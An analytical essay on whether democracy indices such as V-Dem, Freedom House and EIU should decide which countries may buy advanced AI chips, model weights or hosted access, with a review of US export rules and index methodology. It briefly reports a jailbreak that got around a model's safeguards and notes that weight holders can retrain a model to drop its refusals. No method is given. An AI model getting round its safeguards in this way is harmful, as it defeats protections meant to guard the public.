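# Democracy indices as a test of which countries may buy powerful AI

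## What democracy indices are and what it means to gate AI by country

A democracy index is a yearly score or category for how democratic a country is, and most indices rely heavily on expert judgement. Scholars, journalists and aid agencies have used them for decades. A newer idea is to use them when deciding which countries may buy powerful artificial intelligence (AI), whether as the chips that run it, the trained models, or access to a model over the internet. Governments and AI companies already decide this country by country, and some people argue that they should favour democracies.

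A foreign interior ministry might ask an AI company for a language model to search and summarise several million case files. The ministry's staff could use it to clear a backlog of residence permits, but they could also use it to find everyone who ever signed a petition against the government. If nobody at the company knows the ministry well, an employee might suggest looking up the country's democracy score to help decide whether to sell.

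The proposal is reasonable because the scores are public, the company's sales staff cannot change them, and the same rule would apply to every customer, however small or rich. But several organisations publish scores, and they do not all measure the same thing, so the colleague first has to choose which index to use.

### The main indices

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, with contributions from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1, combining the quality of elections and the freedoms they need with checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. Regimes of the World uses V-Dem data to sort countries into four categories. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy has them, but they are not free or fair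 enough. An electoral democracy meets that standard, and a liberal democracy also protects civil liberties and has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies at the end of 2025. V-Dem's steering committee officially endorses the main indices but not the four categories, which weakens any appeal to V-Dem's authority in defense of a gate based on those categories.

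Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, publishes the best-known alternative. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) covers 195 countries and 13 territories in 2025. Each gets 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a total of up to 100, with 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The two totals carry equal weight in deciding whether the place is Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Democracy Without Borders, an advocacy group, reports that 89 countries and territories were rated Free, 52 Partly Free and 67 Not Free. Freedom House assesses the freedoms people enjoy in practice, whoever takes them away, so an insurgent army can lower a country's score just as a government can. Burkina Faso lost 5 points in the latest edition, partly because security forces and allied militias carried out mass killings and partly because Islamist insurgents attacked people of other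 faiths. A company considering a request from a ministry there would want to distinguish the abuses by government forces and their allies from those by insurgents.

The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) belongs to the same group as *The Economist* and sells forecasts to companies and investors. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) gives 167 countries and territories a score from 0 to 10, based on five components: electoral process and pluralism, functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. Countries above 8 are full democracies, those between 6 and 8 are flawed democracies, those between 4 and 6 are hybrid regimes, and those below 4 are authoritarian, according to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026). In its press release for the new edition, EIU (2026) counted 26 full democracies, 48 flawed democracies, 32 hybrid regimes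 and 61 authoritarian regimes.

Political scientists still use Polity widely, but it is hard to see how a seller could use it now, because its data stop in 2018. The Political Instability Task Force, which had paid for the yearly updates, withdrew its support in early 2020, and a new version is still in development. The Polity Project scores states from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (consolidated democracy). It suggests classing states at −6 or below as autocracies, those at +6 or above as democracies, and those in between as "anocracies", meaning mixed or incoherent regimes. Six component measures cover how a country recruits its executive, what constrains that executive, and how political competition works. The data cover only central government institutions. The files also use the codes −66, −77 and −88 for special cases that belong with the anocracies, and a program that read these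 as ordinary scores would place those countries far below any hereditary monarchy.

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) are a governance index, a set of country scores compiled from other organisations' data. The World Bank's *What are the WGI?* lists six dimensions: control of corruption, the rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness, political stability, and "voice and accountability", which is roughly how far citizens can choose their government and hold it to account. The 2025 edition draws on 35 sources, covers more than 200 economies up to 2024, and adds a 0 to 100 scale anchored to fixed benchmark countries. Newer figures may be out, since the World Bank's *What's new in the World Development Indicators, October 2026* (2026) includes governance among the subjects with new data. The WGI have no overall score because, according to the World Bank's *Frequently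 Asked Questions*, a single number would be too broad to interpret, and its margin of error would be hard to work out when the dimensions share sources. Freedom House and EIU are both among the 35 sources, so a seller can't use the WGI as a fully independent check on their scores.

The World Bank's *Usage Advisory* recommends its indicators for research and policy analysis, but warns against treating them as "definitive criteria" in credit ratings, investment risk or other critical financial decisions. It doesn't mention decisions such as whether to sell a language model to an interior ministry, but the warning seems to apply to those too.

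International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, scores 174 countries on 30 indices, grouped under representation, rights, rule of law and participation. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) rejects a single "mash-up" index because countries can organise democracy in different ways and realise its principles to different degrees. A seller who cared mainly about independent courts could look up the scores for courts, but would then have to argue that courts are what matters for this sale.

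### What is for sale, and what the seller can take back

"Selling AI" covers several quite different transactions, and they differ most in what the seller can do after regretting one.

| What the buyer gets | What the seller can do later | What stays with the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | Refuse new orders, stop repairs and software updates | Working chips, which can run anybody's models |
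| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Withhold newer versions, sue over a broken licence | A model that the buyer can run, copy and retrain without the seller |
| Hosted access (use of a model on the seller's computers) | Monitor use, restrict it, close the account | Every answer the model has already produced |
| A custom government system (a model fitted to an agency's data and procedures) | Anything from a complete shutdown to very little, depending on where the model runs | The cleaned-up data, the surrounding software and trained staff |

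Weights are the extreme case because the holder can copy them to another building or country within hours of delivery. The holder can also retrain the model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. A licence may forbid both, but to enforce it the seller would have to discover the breach and then find a court willing to act against a government, quite possibly that government's own court.

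Hosted access is at the other end because the seller can revoke it, but revoking it doesn't undo what the customer has already done. If an interior ministry spends a month producing a list of people who signed a petition and the company closes its account in the fifth week, the ministry still has the list. Cutting off a customer only limits harm that the seller notices in time. That depends on how much of the customer's use the seller can see, and some government customers will ask for contracts that let it see very little.

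The same custom system might call a model on the seller's servers, where the seller can switch it off, or run inside the ministry's own data centre. An agency with secret files has good reasons to insist on running it in-house. The ministry then has the weights in its building, however the contract describes the arrangement.

A seller therefore relies more on a country score when it hands over weights than when it hosts the model. With hosted access, the score can be a first filter, and the seller can correct some mistakes later by watching what the customer does. It can't do that once the customer has the weights, so the initial decision has to hold for as long as the model is useful. A democracy score is a poor basis for such a long-term decision because it describes a year that has already ended. The ministry may have a different minister, or the country a different regime, well before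 the model is obsolete.

### The gate and its two errors

A gate is a rule that admits or refuses a buyer before any sale. The cutoff is the lowest score or category the rule admits. The company has to choose the cutoff itself, because the index contains no guidance on where to set it. A gate that admitted only EIU's top category would cover 26 countries, and adding flawed democracies would raise the total to 74.

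EIU classed France as a flawed democracy in the previous edition of its index and as a full democracy in the latest one, though France's world ranking stayed at 26th. France has crossed the line between the two categories more than once because its score is so close to it. If only full democracies could buy powerful AI, a seller would have had to refuse a French ministry one year and could have sold to it the next, even though the way France is governed had changed little.

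A gate can make two kinds of error. A wrong admission occurs when a country passes but the buyer goes on to misuse the system, as when an interior ministry uses it to compile a list of petitioners. A wrong refusal keeps out a buyer who would not have misused it, such as a ministry with a real backlog of residence permits, which must then keep processing them by hand. If the score carries any information about misuse, raising the cutoff will generally reduce wrong admissions and increase wrong refusals. The seller needs better information about the buyer to reduce both at once.

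A wrong admission is also easier to detect than a wrong refusal. Journalists and courts sometimes expose wrong admissions, but nobody can observe what a refused ministry would have done with the system. A company that adjusts its gate only in response to scandals will therefore tend to tighten it, and will have no similar signal that it has gone too far. Tightening might still be right for model weights, where a wrong admission is permanent, but it is harder to justify for hosted access.

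### Two senses of validity

Whether the colleague's proposal is good depends on the score's validity, in two senses. The score should measure what its publisher says it measures, and that should be what the seller wants to know about. It should also predict the outcome that matters for the decision.

A score can measure what its publisher intends without measuring what an AI seller cares about. Denmark rose from seventh to third place in EIU's latest ranking, mainly because public confidence in the functioning of government improved, partly after the government's handling of a stand-off with the United States over Greenland. That may be a fair reason to raise a country's democracy score, but it has very little bearing on what the Danish police would do with a language model. Similarly, a gate based on the WGI's political stability score would have counted the attacks of September 11, 2001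 against the United States. The country's score fell between 2000 and 2002, which the World Bank attributes to fears of terrorism after the attacks and not to any change in the political process.

In *Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data*, Kapoor, Malani and colleagues (2020) tested the predictive value of democracy scores on a question unrelated to AI, whether less democratic governments tamper with their health statistics. They took the daily cases and deaths that each country reported up to June 30, 2020, and measured how far the figures strayed from their seven-day average. They argued that a government has no reason to add noise to its data, so unusually smooth figures suggest manipulation. They then compared this variation with four democracy scores, from EIU, Freedom House, V-Dem and Polity.

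On all four scores, more democratic countries had death figures that varied more from day to day. The same was true of cases on three of the scores, while the Polity result was too uncertain to count. But the scores accounted for only 6% to 11% of the variation in deaths and 1% to 3% in cases. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, since a yearly country score cannot explain daily changes. A more serious worry is that a country with more deaths will have bigger daily swings even if every figure is honest, and the median full democracy had reported about 131 deaths per million people, against fewer than 9 in the median authoritarian state. The controls that Kapoor and colleagues tried, such as income and the share of people over 65, do not directly address this. With those controls, the link disappeared for cases but remained for deaths. There is probably some signal on average across more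 than 150 countries, but a seller has to judge a single ministry.

EIU reports a stronger relationship between democracy scores and operational risk, which is the danger that politics, regulation or disorder will disrupt a business. Countries with higher democracy scores have lower risk, except for China and the Gulf states, which have little democracy and notably low risk. EIU produces both sets of scores, so part of the agreement may come from the same firm's analysts judging the same countries twice. Operational risk is also the wrong outcome for an AI seller to use, because a country can be an excellent place to do business while its government puts critics under surveillance, and a well-run interior ministry might even be better at that surveillance.

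A democracy score can predict one outcome well and another badly, so calling it valid or invalid in general makes little sense. The seller has to name the outcome before anyone can test whether the score predicts it.

### How existing AI gates work

The known AI gates rely on lists of countries, not democracy scores. Officials or company lawyers choose the countries, and they can consider alliances, sanctions, trade or anything else. They may well consult a democracy index, but no government or AI company is known to have published a rule that makes a particular score a condition of access.

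Under a score-based gate, the seller would promise to follow a number that someone else controls, even in years when it excludes an ally or a large customer. Score-based gates for AI have no track record, so the nearest evidence comes from foreign aid, where donors have tied money to governance scores, and from sales of arms and surveillance technology, where some misuse is already documented.

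## Stating what the gate is meant to prevent

The employee who suggests looking up a democracy score for the interior ministry's country is probably worried about the people who signed the petition. An official in Washington considering the same sale might worry more that the ministry's chips would end up in China. An independent court could protect the petitioners but would do very little to stop smuggling. The seller therefore has to decide which harm the gate is meant to prevent before deciding what to measure.

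### Five harms and what restrains them

Democracy scores bear most directly on repression at home. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes how a surveillance system could infer the most private details of every citizen's life by analysing widely available information on a huge scale. If a ministry used such a system to compile a list of petitioners, an independent court could order it to delete the list, a legislature could question the minister, and a newspaper could reveal that the list exists. Elections protect the petitioners less well, because critics of a government are often unpopular and a majority may vote for the party that watches them. A seller worried about repression should probably look at courts, the press and civil liberties before how fairly a country counts votes.

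A country can have independent judges and still permit much of what the seller fears, because courts can only enforce the law as it stands. Amodei points out that American agencies can buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he wants the law changed to stop this.

A leader might also use AI to take or keep power unlawfully. Amodei's example is an automated drone army that obeys orders human soldiers might refuse. The legislature, the courts and an army that answers to the law ought to matter most here, but Amodei worries that AI could let a leader bypass all of them, perhaps quickly or in secret. Last year's score for a legislature measures how well it restrained a leader who still needed soldiers and clerks. In a closed autocracy somebody has already seized power, although AI might make that person harder to remove. A gate that admits only democracies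 therefore allows sales to the countries where a leader could still use AI to end democracy.

Democracies have some reason not to attack other states, because voters would pay for a war and legislators would have to fund it. Political scientists have long observed that democracies very rarely fight each other, but they do fight other kinds of state. The United States and Britain, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 after votes in both legislatures. Governments also keep cyberattacks secret, so most voters never get the chance to object. A seller worried about attacks on other states would learn more from a country's disputes with its neighbours than from the quality of its elections.

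Diversion means that an approved buyer passes the product to somebody the seller would have refused. Preventing it takes export laws, customs officers who inspect shipments, and company registers that show who really owns a firm. A free press may help by exposing smugglers, but elections do little to prevent diversion. Of the indices discussed so far, the World Bank's scores for control of corruption and government effectiveness come closest to measuring what the seller needs to know, and an efficient autocracy could score well on government effectiveness. Even a capable government has to want to stop the smuggling.

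The type of government matters least when the threat is criminals and terrorists. In 1995, the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, though Japan had free elections and independent courts. Amodei's main remedy for this kind of misuse is to have independent experts test the most powerful models for biological, cyber and other risks, and to give governments the power to block a model that fails. If a model will help anyone make a weapon, a seller can't fix that by checking the customer's nationality.

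This is reasoning about how institutions work, and a country with good courts could still misuse surveillance tools as often as its neighbours. But it suggests that a democracy score alone can't screen for all five harms.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The lists governments have used for AI were mostly meant to prevent diversion. On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Officials sorted countries into three groups. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) put the middle group at about 150 countries. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law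 firm's guide for its clients, listed the members of the other two.

| Group | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favoured | Canada; the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand | No cap | Almost no restrictions |
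| Middle | About 150 others | About 50,000 per country through 2027 | Refusal by default, except for American and favoured-country companies that store the weights securely |
| Barred | 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | Refusal by default | Refusal by default |

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the national cap, because officials expected most of them to come from universities, hospitals and similar buyers. A country in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, energy and security.

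All 18 favoured countries are democracies, but democracy was not among the rule's stated criteria. According to Gibson Dunn, officials judged that these governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies", and that firms there would use AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave much the same reasons, and neither account mentions elections, courts or a free press.

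The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, did have repression in mind when it wrote the rule. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) named the dangers as chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, and human rights abuses including mass surveillance. But the rule dealt with surveillance mainly through conditions on individual buyers. Companies in the middle group could buy far more chips if they became "validated end users", which meant accepting security requirements and promising not to use the chips to violate human rights (Winter-Levy, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, 2025). It seems sensible to assess surveillance risk buyer by buyer, because an interior ministry and a children's hospital in the same city pose very different risks, whereas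 a country's customs service affects every buyer there.

The countries left out of the top group make the purpose clearer. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the middle group. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal were missing from the top group, and that India, Israel and Switzerland shared the middle one with Yemen. CSIS inferred an unofficial second test, whether a country could enforce export controls as strictly as the United States does. Gibson Dunn came to a similar view of what the middle countries had in common. These are outsiders' readings, but they fit the stated criteria. The middle group also doesn't match any common democracy index, since Yemen and Switzerland score far apart on those indices.

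The barred group came from an existing list of arms embargoes. Gibson Dunn's version includes Cyprus, a member of the European Union with competitive elections. A seller who used the list to identify repressive governments would therefore refuse a Cypriot ministry for reasons unrelated to how Cyprus treats its citizens.

The rule was also a weak defence against criminals and terrorists, because it exempted open-weight models. Anyone planning an attack could have downloaded the best of these without a licence.

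### Withdrawal and replacement

The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule would burden American companies, and it would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". A democracy gate would also damage relations, perhaps more severely, because telling a government that its country is not democratic enough is more insulting than telling it that its customs service needs to improve.

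The announcement only told officials not to enforce the rule. A year later, on May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this instruction was also a rule, and that the department should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters that the original rule was still legally in effect. By then the department had also drafted and withdrawn a plan to require permits for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The department formally repealed the original rule in late 2026, according to Gayed's investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

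The current chip rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the arms-embargoed ones, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of diversion risks. Brazil and Indonesia were added even though they hold competitive elections, and Thailand even though it is an old treaty ally of the United States. American companies that meet certain conditions are exempt in those five countries, so a Brazilian firm may need a licence for chips that an American firm could install in Brazil without one.

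The same rule covers data centres abroad that rent significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the congressional Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described the purpose as stopping Chinese AI firms from using American chips remotely. The location of the chips was no longer a good guide to who was using them.

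### The order of June 2026

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

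Anthropic's statement mentions no exemption for allies. A Canadian hospital or a Japanese carmaker would have lost the models at the same moment as a customer in a dictatorship, as would companies in the other 16 countries that the Diffusion Framework had favoured. British citizens also counted as foreign nationals, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

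Most of what the public knows about the reasons for the order comes from Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government did not publish it. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could also find them.

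If Anthropic understood the reason for the order correctly, the order was a poor match for the harm, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Officials may have restricted foreigners because export control law let them, rather than because they judged those users to be more dangerous. A democracy gate would have matched the harm no better, since it would have let in criminals from democracies such as Denmark.

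The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access began to return on July 1, according to the company's notice quoted by Willison (2026). The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it gave allied governments a reason to distrust hosted access. Hosting is safer for the seller because the seller can cut a customer off, but the seller's government can use that same power to cut off a friendly country without warning. Some allied governments may start asking for model weights instead.

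They also can't look up the current rules. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration has not released its newer framework for advanced models, and that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Company lists and ownership rules

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own lists of places where they offer their services. In 2025 both lists left out China but included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose citizens do not elect their rulers, so neither company required a country to be a democracy.

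A company can easily evade a list of countries by opening an office somewhere else, so sellers and governments also look at ownership. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from regions it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) had a similar test. A company in a favoured country lost favoured treatment if its headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the favoured countries, so a Polish firm's data centre in Germany would not have counted as German. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

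Ownership tests make sense against diversion, because a parent company can tell a subsidiary to hand over what it buys. They are much less useful against repression. A surveillance contractor owned in Stockholm can work for a police force anywhere, and a democracy gate that checked the score of the owner's country would let it through. The designer has to specify whether the gate checks the owner's country or the country of the people the system will be used on, and for repression it should surely be the second.

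### The case for favouring democracies

People who want to favour democracies are usually concerned with which countries will hold the most power, not just with whether one ministry misuses one model. Amodei expects powerful AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and compares a country with it facing a country without it to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If AI also makes repression deeper and perhaps permanent, it matters a great deal that the most powerful countries are democracies, or at least have strong protections against AI-driven repression.

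Amodei therefore proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety testing, defend each other, and spread the benefits of AI, for example by agreeing on how to approve new medicines. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it. The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and then admit other countries willing to meet its standards, ideally until every country had joined.

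This contains two arguments, and a democracy score has to do something different for each. If the aim is to keep the balance of power in favour of democracies, the seller cares about the buyer's type of government itself, and the score only has to measure that correctly. Nobody needs to show that a particular buyer would misuse a particular model. But this argument applies only to buyers large enough to affect the balance, so it gives a seller a serious reason to keep advanced chips from China but hardly any reason to refuse a case-file system to a small autocracy's residence office.

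If the aim is to prevent repression, the size of the country doesn't matter, but the seller needs evidence that a low score predicts misuse. Amodei's entry test for latecomers is based on safeguards, which is closer to what the seller wants to know. The test could also embarrass the coalition's founders, presumably including the United States, which by Amodei's account has not yet closed the gap that lets agencies buy personal data in bulk. A coalition that took its standards seriously would have to apply them to its democratic members too.

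Amodei also has conflicting commercial interests in who may buy AI. A wider market would bring Anthropic more customers, while tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors.

### The case for a public score

A seller could agree with all of this and still choose the favoured countries by hand. The argument for using a published score is more practical, and the history of the American lists provides some support for it.

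With a published score and a fixed cutoff, a buyer could quickly check whether its country qualified. Under the American system, customers in allied countries lost two models overnight because of an order they could not read. A country's score can also change, as France's did when it moved between EIU categories, but the index publisher announces the change and the seller can promise a notice period.

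Scores are also harder to change by lobbying. Nvidia and Oracle campaigned intensely against the Diffusion Framework, and Winter-Levy describes the rule as full of compromises and exceptions after a long fight between government agencies. A chipmaker can't easily persuade V-Dem's experts that a country that buys many of its chips has independent courts. It can still press the government to use a more lenient index or a lower cutoff, so scores only protect against lobbying once the government has settled those choices. Governments can also press the publishers of an index. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after investigations found irregularities in the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia.

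Using an index also saves work. Before the framework, the United States handled some sales deal by deal. According to Winter-Levy, the Emirati technology company G42 spent months negotiating for Nvidia chips, which frustrated most of the people involved, and officials wanted a more standardised process. A small AI company has even less capacity to investigate ministries in 150 countries, but it can look up a score with almost no effort.

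But the slow negotiation led G42 to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take on Microsoft as a partner. These steps reduced the risk of diversion, and a democracy score would not have produced them, because a company can do little to change its country's score. The Diffusion Framework also let governments double their cap by signing an agreement, whereas a government that wanted to pass a democracy gate might have to reform its courts and wait several years for the experts to notice. The difficulty of raising a score quickly is partly an advantage for the seller, since a promise is easier to fake than a working judiciary, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs a model this year.

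The practical case justifies using a score as a first filter for hosted access, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of harm.

### Ryan's objections

Within days of Amodei's essay, Ryan (2026) objected in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, that the dangers do not stop at the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their country belonged to the coalition, and so would a failure to control an AI system. Ryan argues that a coalition of friendly countries is badly placed to manage such risks, because doing so requires verification and legitimacy. Verification means seeing what happens where the risks are, and legitimacy means that the people expected to follow the rules helped write them.

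Ryan's model is the nuclear age, when governments designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency for rivals as well as friends. He concedes that inspection is harder for biology and software, and recalls that the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, after a decade of work. He sees this as a reason to start designing inspections early. He wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin a process on verification, and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set the testing standards. Many of these countries are developing countries, which Amodei mentions mainly as recipients of benefits.

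Ryan seems right about terrorism and loss of control, and the point counts against a democracy gate as much as against a coalition. A seller that refuses a country also loses information. A company that hosts a model for a foreign laboratory can see some of the laboratory's queries, but it can see none of them if it refuses and the laboratory downloads an open model instead.

The objection is much weaker when the aim is to prevent repression. An interior ministry that tracks down petitioners does most of its harm inside its own borders, and its government has little reason to welcome inspectors. The nuclear precedent doesn't rule out selective sales either. In 1974 India, a democracy, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls, while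 the treaty and its inspections continued. Governments could likewise negotiate worldwide rules on dangerous models and still refuse to equip a secret police force. The Indian case suggests that they should consider what is being bought as well as the buyer's form of government.

The public score has a legitimacy problem that its supporters may underestimate. V-Dem, Freedom House and EIU have their headquarters in Sweden, the United States and Britain. Their scores may be perfectly fair, but a refused government can easily present them as the opinion of the countries refusing it. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai already describes American policy as moving toward a global licensing system centred on Washington. Publishing the method would partly address that complaint, because a government could at least see how it had lost points.

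### Allies and democracies

People arguing for country gates often switch from "democracy" to "ally" without comment, which is easy to do because many of America's closest allies are democracies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of American allies. Winter-Levy wrote that officials did not want computing power to move to "nondemocratic, nonallied states", which leaves open what they wanted for a nondemocratic ally or a nonallied democracy. Amodei's coalition combines shared democratic values with mutual defence.

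A test of democracy and a test of alignment with Washington would give different results often enough to matter. India is a democracy with a tradition of nonalignment, and Switzerland is a neutral democracy. Ireland made the list of 18 although it belongs to no military alliance, while Poland, which is in NATO, did not. The stand-off over Greenland helped Denmark rise in EIU's ranking, but it might have lowered Denmark's standing that same year under a gate based on friendship with Washington.

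Alliance is probably the better guide for an American seller worried about attacks on the United States, though a seller in Delhi or Geneva would have a different list of friendly countries. Neither label is much use for predicting diversion without evidence about export controls. Alliance is almost no help in predicting repression, because a loyal ally can still be brutal to its own people. Its interior ministry might guard every chip carefully and still use them to find people who signed a petition.

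## Choosing an index and seeing where the indices disagree

A seller who wants to protect the petitioners still has to choose which index to use for the interior ministry's country. The choice hardly matters for Denmark or North Korea. But V-Dem classes India, Hungary, Indonesia and Singapore as autocracies, while EIU has classed all four as democracies. More than 1.7 billion people live in these countries. Much of the disagreement arises because the organisations ask different questions and combine the answers differently.

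### How V-Dem corrects its experts

V-Dem usually has about five experts answer each question about a country. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 85% of the experts are academics and about two-thirds are citizens or residents of a country they rate. One question asks how free an election was of violence by people outside the government. The experts choose from five answers, from widespread violence with many deaths (0) to a peaceful election (4).

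Two experts can agree about what happened and still choose different answers, because one person's "somewhat" is another's "not really". V-Dem handles this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. The model assumes that the true level of violence lies on a continuous scale, that each expert sees it with some error, and that each has personal thresholds for moving from one answer to the next. It estimates those thresholds and each expert's reliability from where the experts agree and disagree, and gives reliable experts more weight.

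This works well when several people rate the same country, but an expert on Ghana and an expert on Peru may have no cases in common. So V-Dem has about 700 experts who rate more than one country over many years, and about 350 who have rated several countries at a single date. It also asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented countries. If the Ghana expert rates these more harshly than other experts do, the model adjusts Ghana's score upward to correct for that strictness.

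Coppedge and colleagues concede that even this much overlap does not fully solve the problem of comparing countries. They therefore also treat a run of years in which no expert changed an answer as a single year, which gives more influence to the experts who rated several countries. The remaining error should worry a seller more than a historian following Ghana over a century, because a gate only compares countries with each other or with a fixed line.

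### The two V-Dem formulas

V-Dem then combines related questions into broader scores from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index combines five of these scores, which cover elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage, and freedom of expression. Some inputs are matters of fact, such as whether voters directly elect the head of government (V-Dem Institute, *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators*, 2026).

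The index is halfway between an average and a product:

- Average = elected officials/8 + clean elections/4 + association/4 + suffrage/8 + expression/4
- Product = elected officials × clean elections × association × suffrage × expression
- Electoral Democracy Index = (average + product)/2

Suppose a country has full suffrage and a fully elected government (1 and 1), fairly clean elections (0.8), fairly free associations (0.8) and a weaker press (0.6). The weighted average is 0.80, the product is 0.384, and the index, midway between them, is 0.59. If the government then starts rigging elections and the clean-elections score halves to 0.4, the average falls only to 0.70, but the product falls to 0.192 and the index to 0.45. V-Dem included the product because free association is worth less when the government decides who wins. It is still worth something, so V-Dem also included the average.

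The Liberal Democracy Index adds the liberal component, which is the plain average of three scores: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. If E is the Electoral Democracy Index and L is the liberal component, then:

Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

V-Dem chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with a perfect liberal component but an electoral score of only 0.5 would score 0.5 overall.

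The United Kingdom had an electoral score of 0.77 and a liberal component of 0.90 in 2025. Raising 0.77 to the power 1.585 gives 0.661. The three terms are then 0.165, 0.225 and 0.297, which add up to 0.69, the score that Nord and colleagues published.

Under this formula, a 0.1 improvement in the liberal component raises the overall score by about 0.067 in a country with an electoral score of 0.9, but by only about 0.032 in a country with an electoral score of 0.3. That makes sense for measuring democracy, since good courts do not make a country democratic if nobody can vote the government out. But the petitioners in an undemocratic country need the court at least as much, and improvements in their courts count about half as much toward the overall score.

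A seller worried about repression could therefore use the liberal component by itself. On that measure, Singapore scores 0.77 and Jordan 0.76, slightly above the United States at 0.75, although V-Dem classes Singapore as an electoral autocracy and Jordan as a closed one. Either their courts and legislatures restrain the government about as well as America's did in 2025, or the component misses something that matters to people who petition a court. The score alone doesn't show which is true, so a seller who chose this component because courts protect people would want to find out before approving a sale to a Jordanian security agency.

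### How Freedom House and EIU award points

Freedom House also relies on expert judgement, from a team of 134 analysts and 28 advisers (Freedom House, 2026). The analysts propose scores, defend them at regional meetings, and settle on a consensus. They start from the previous year's score and typically change it only after an event such as a crackdown on the media. V-Dem instead keeps its experts apart and uses their disagreement to estimate how uncertain each score is. Freedom House's consensus gives the seller one number, with no measure of how much the analysts disagreed.

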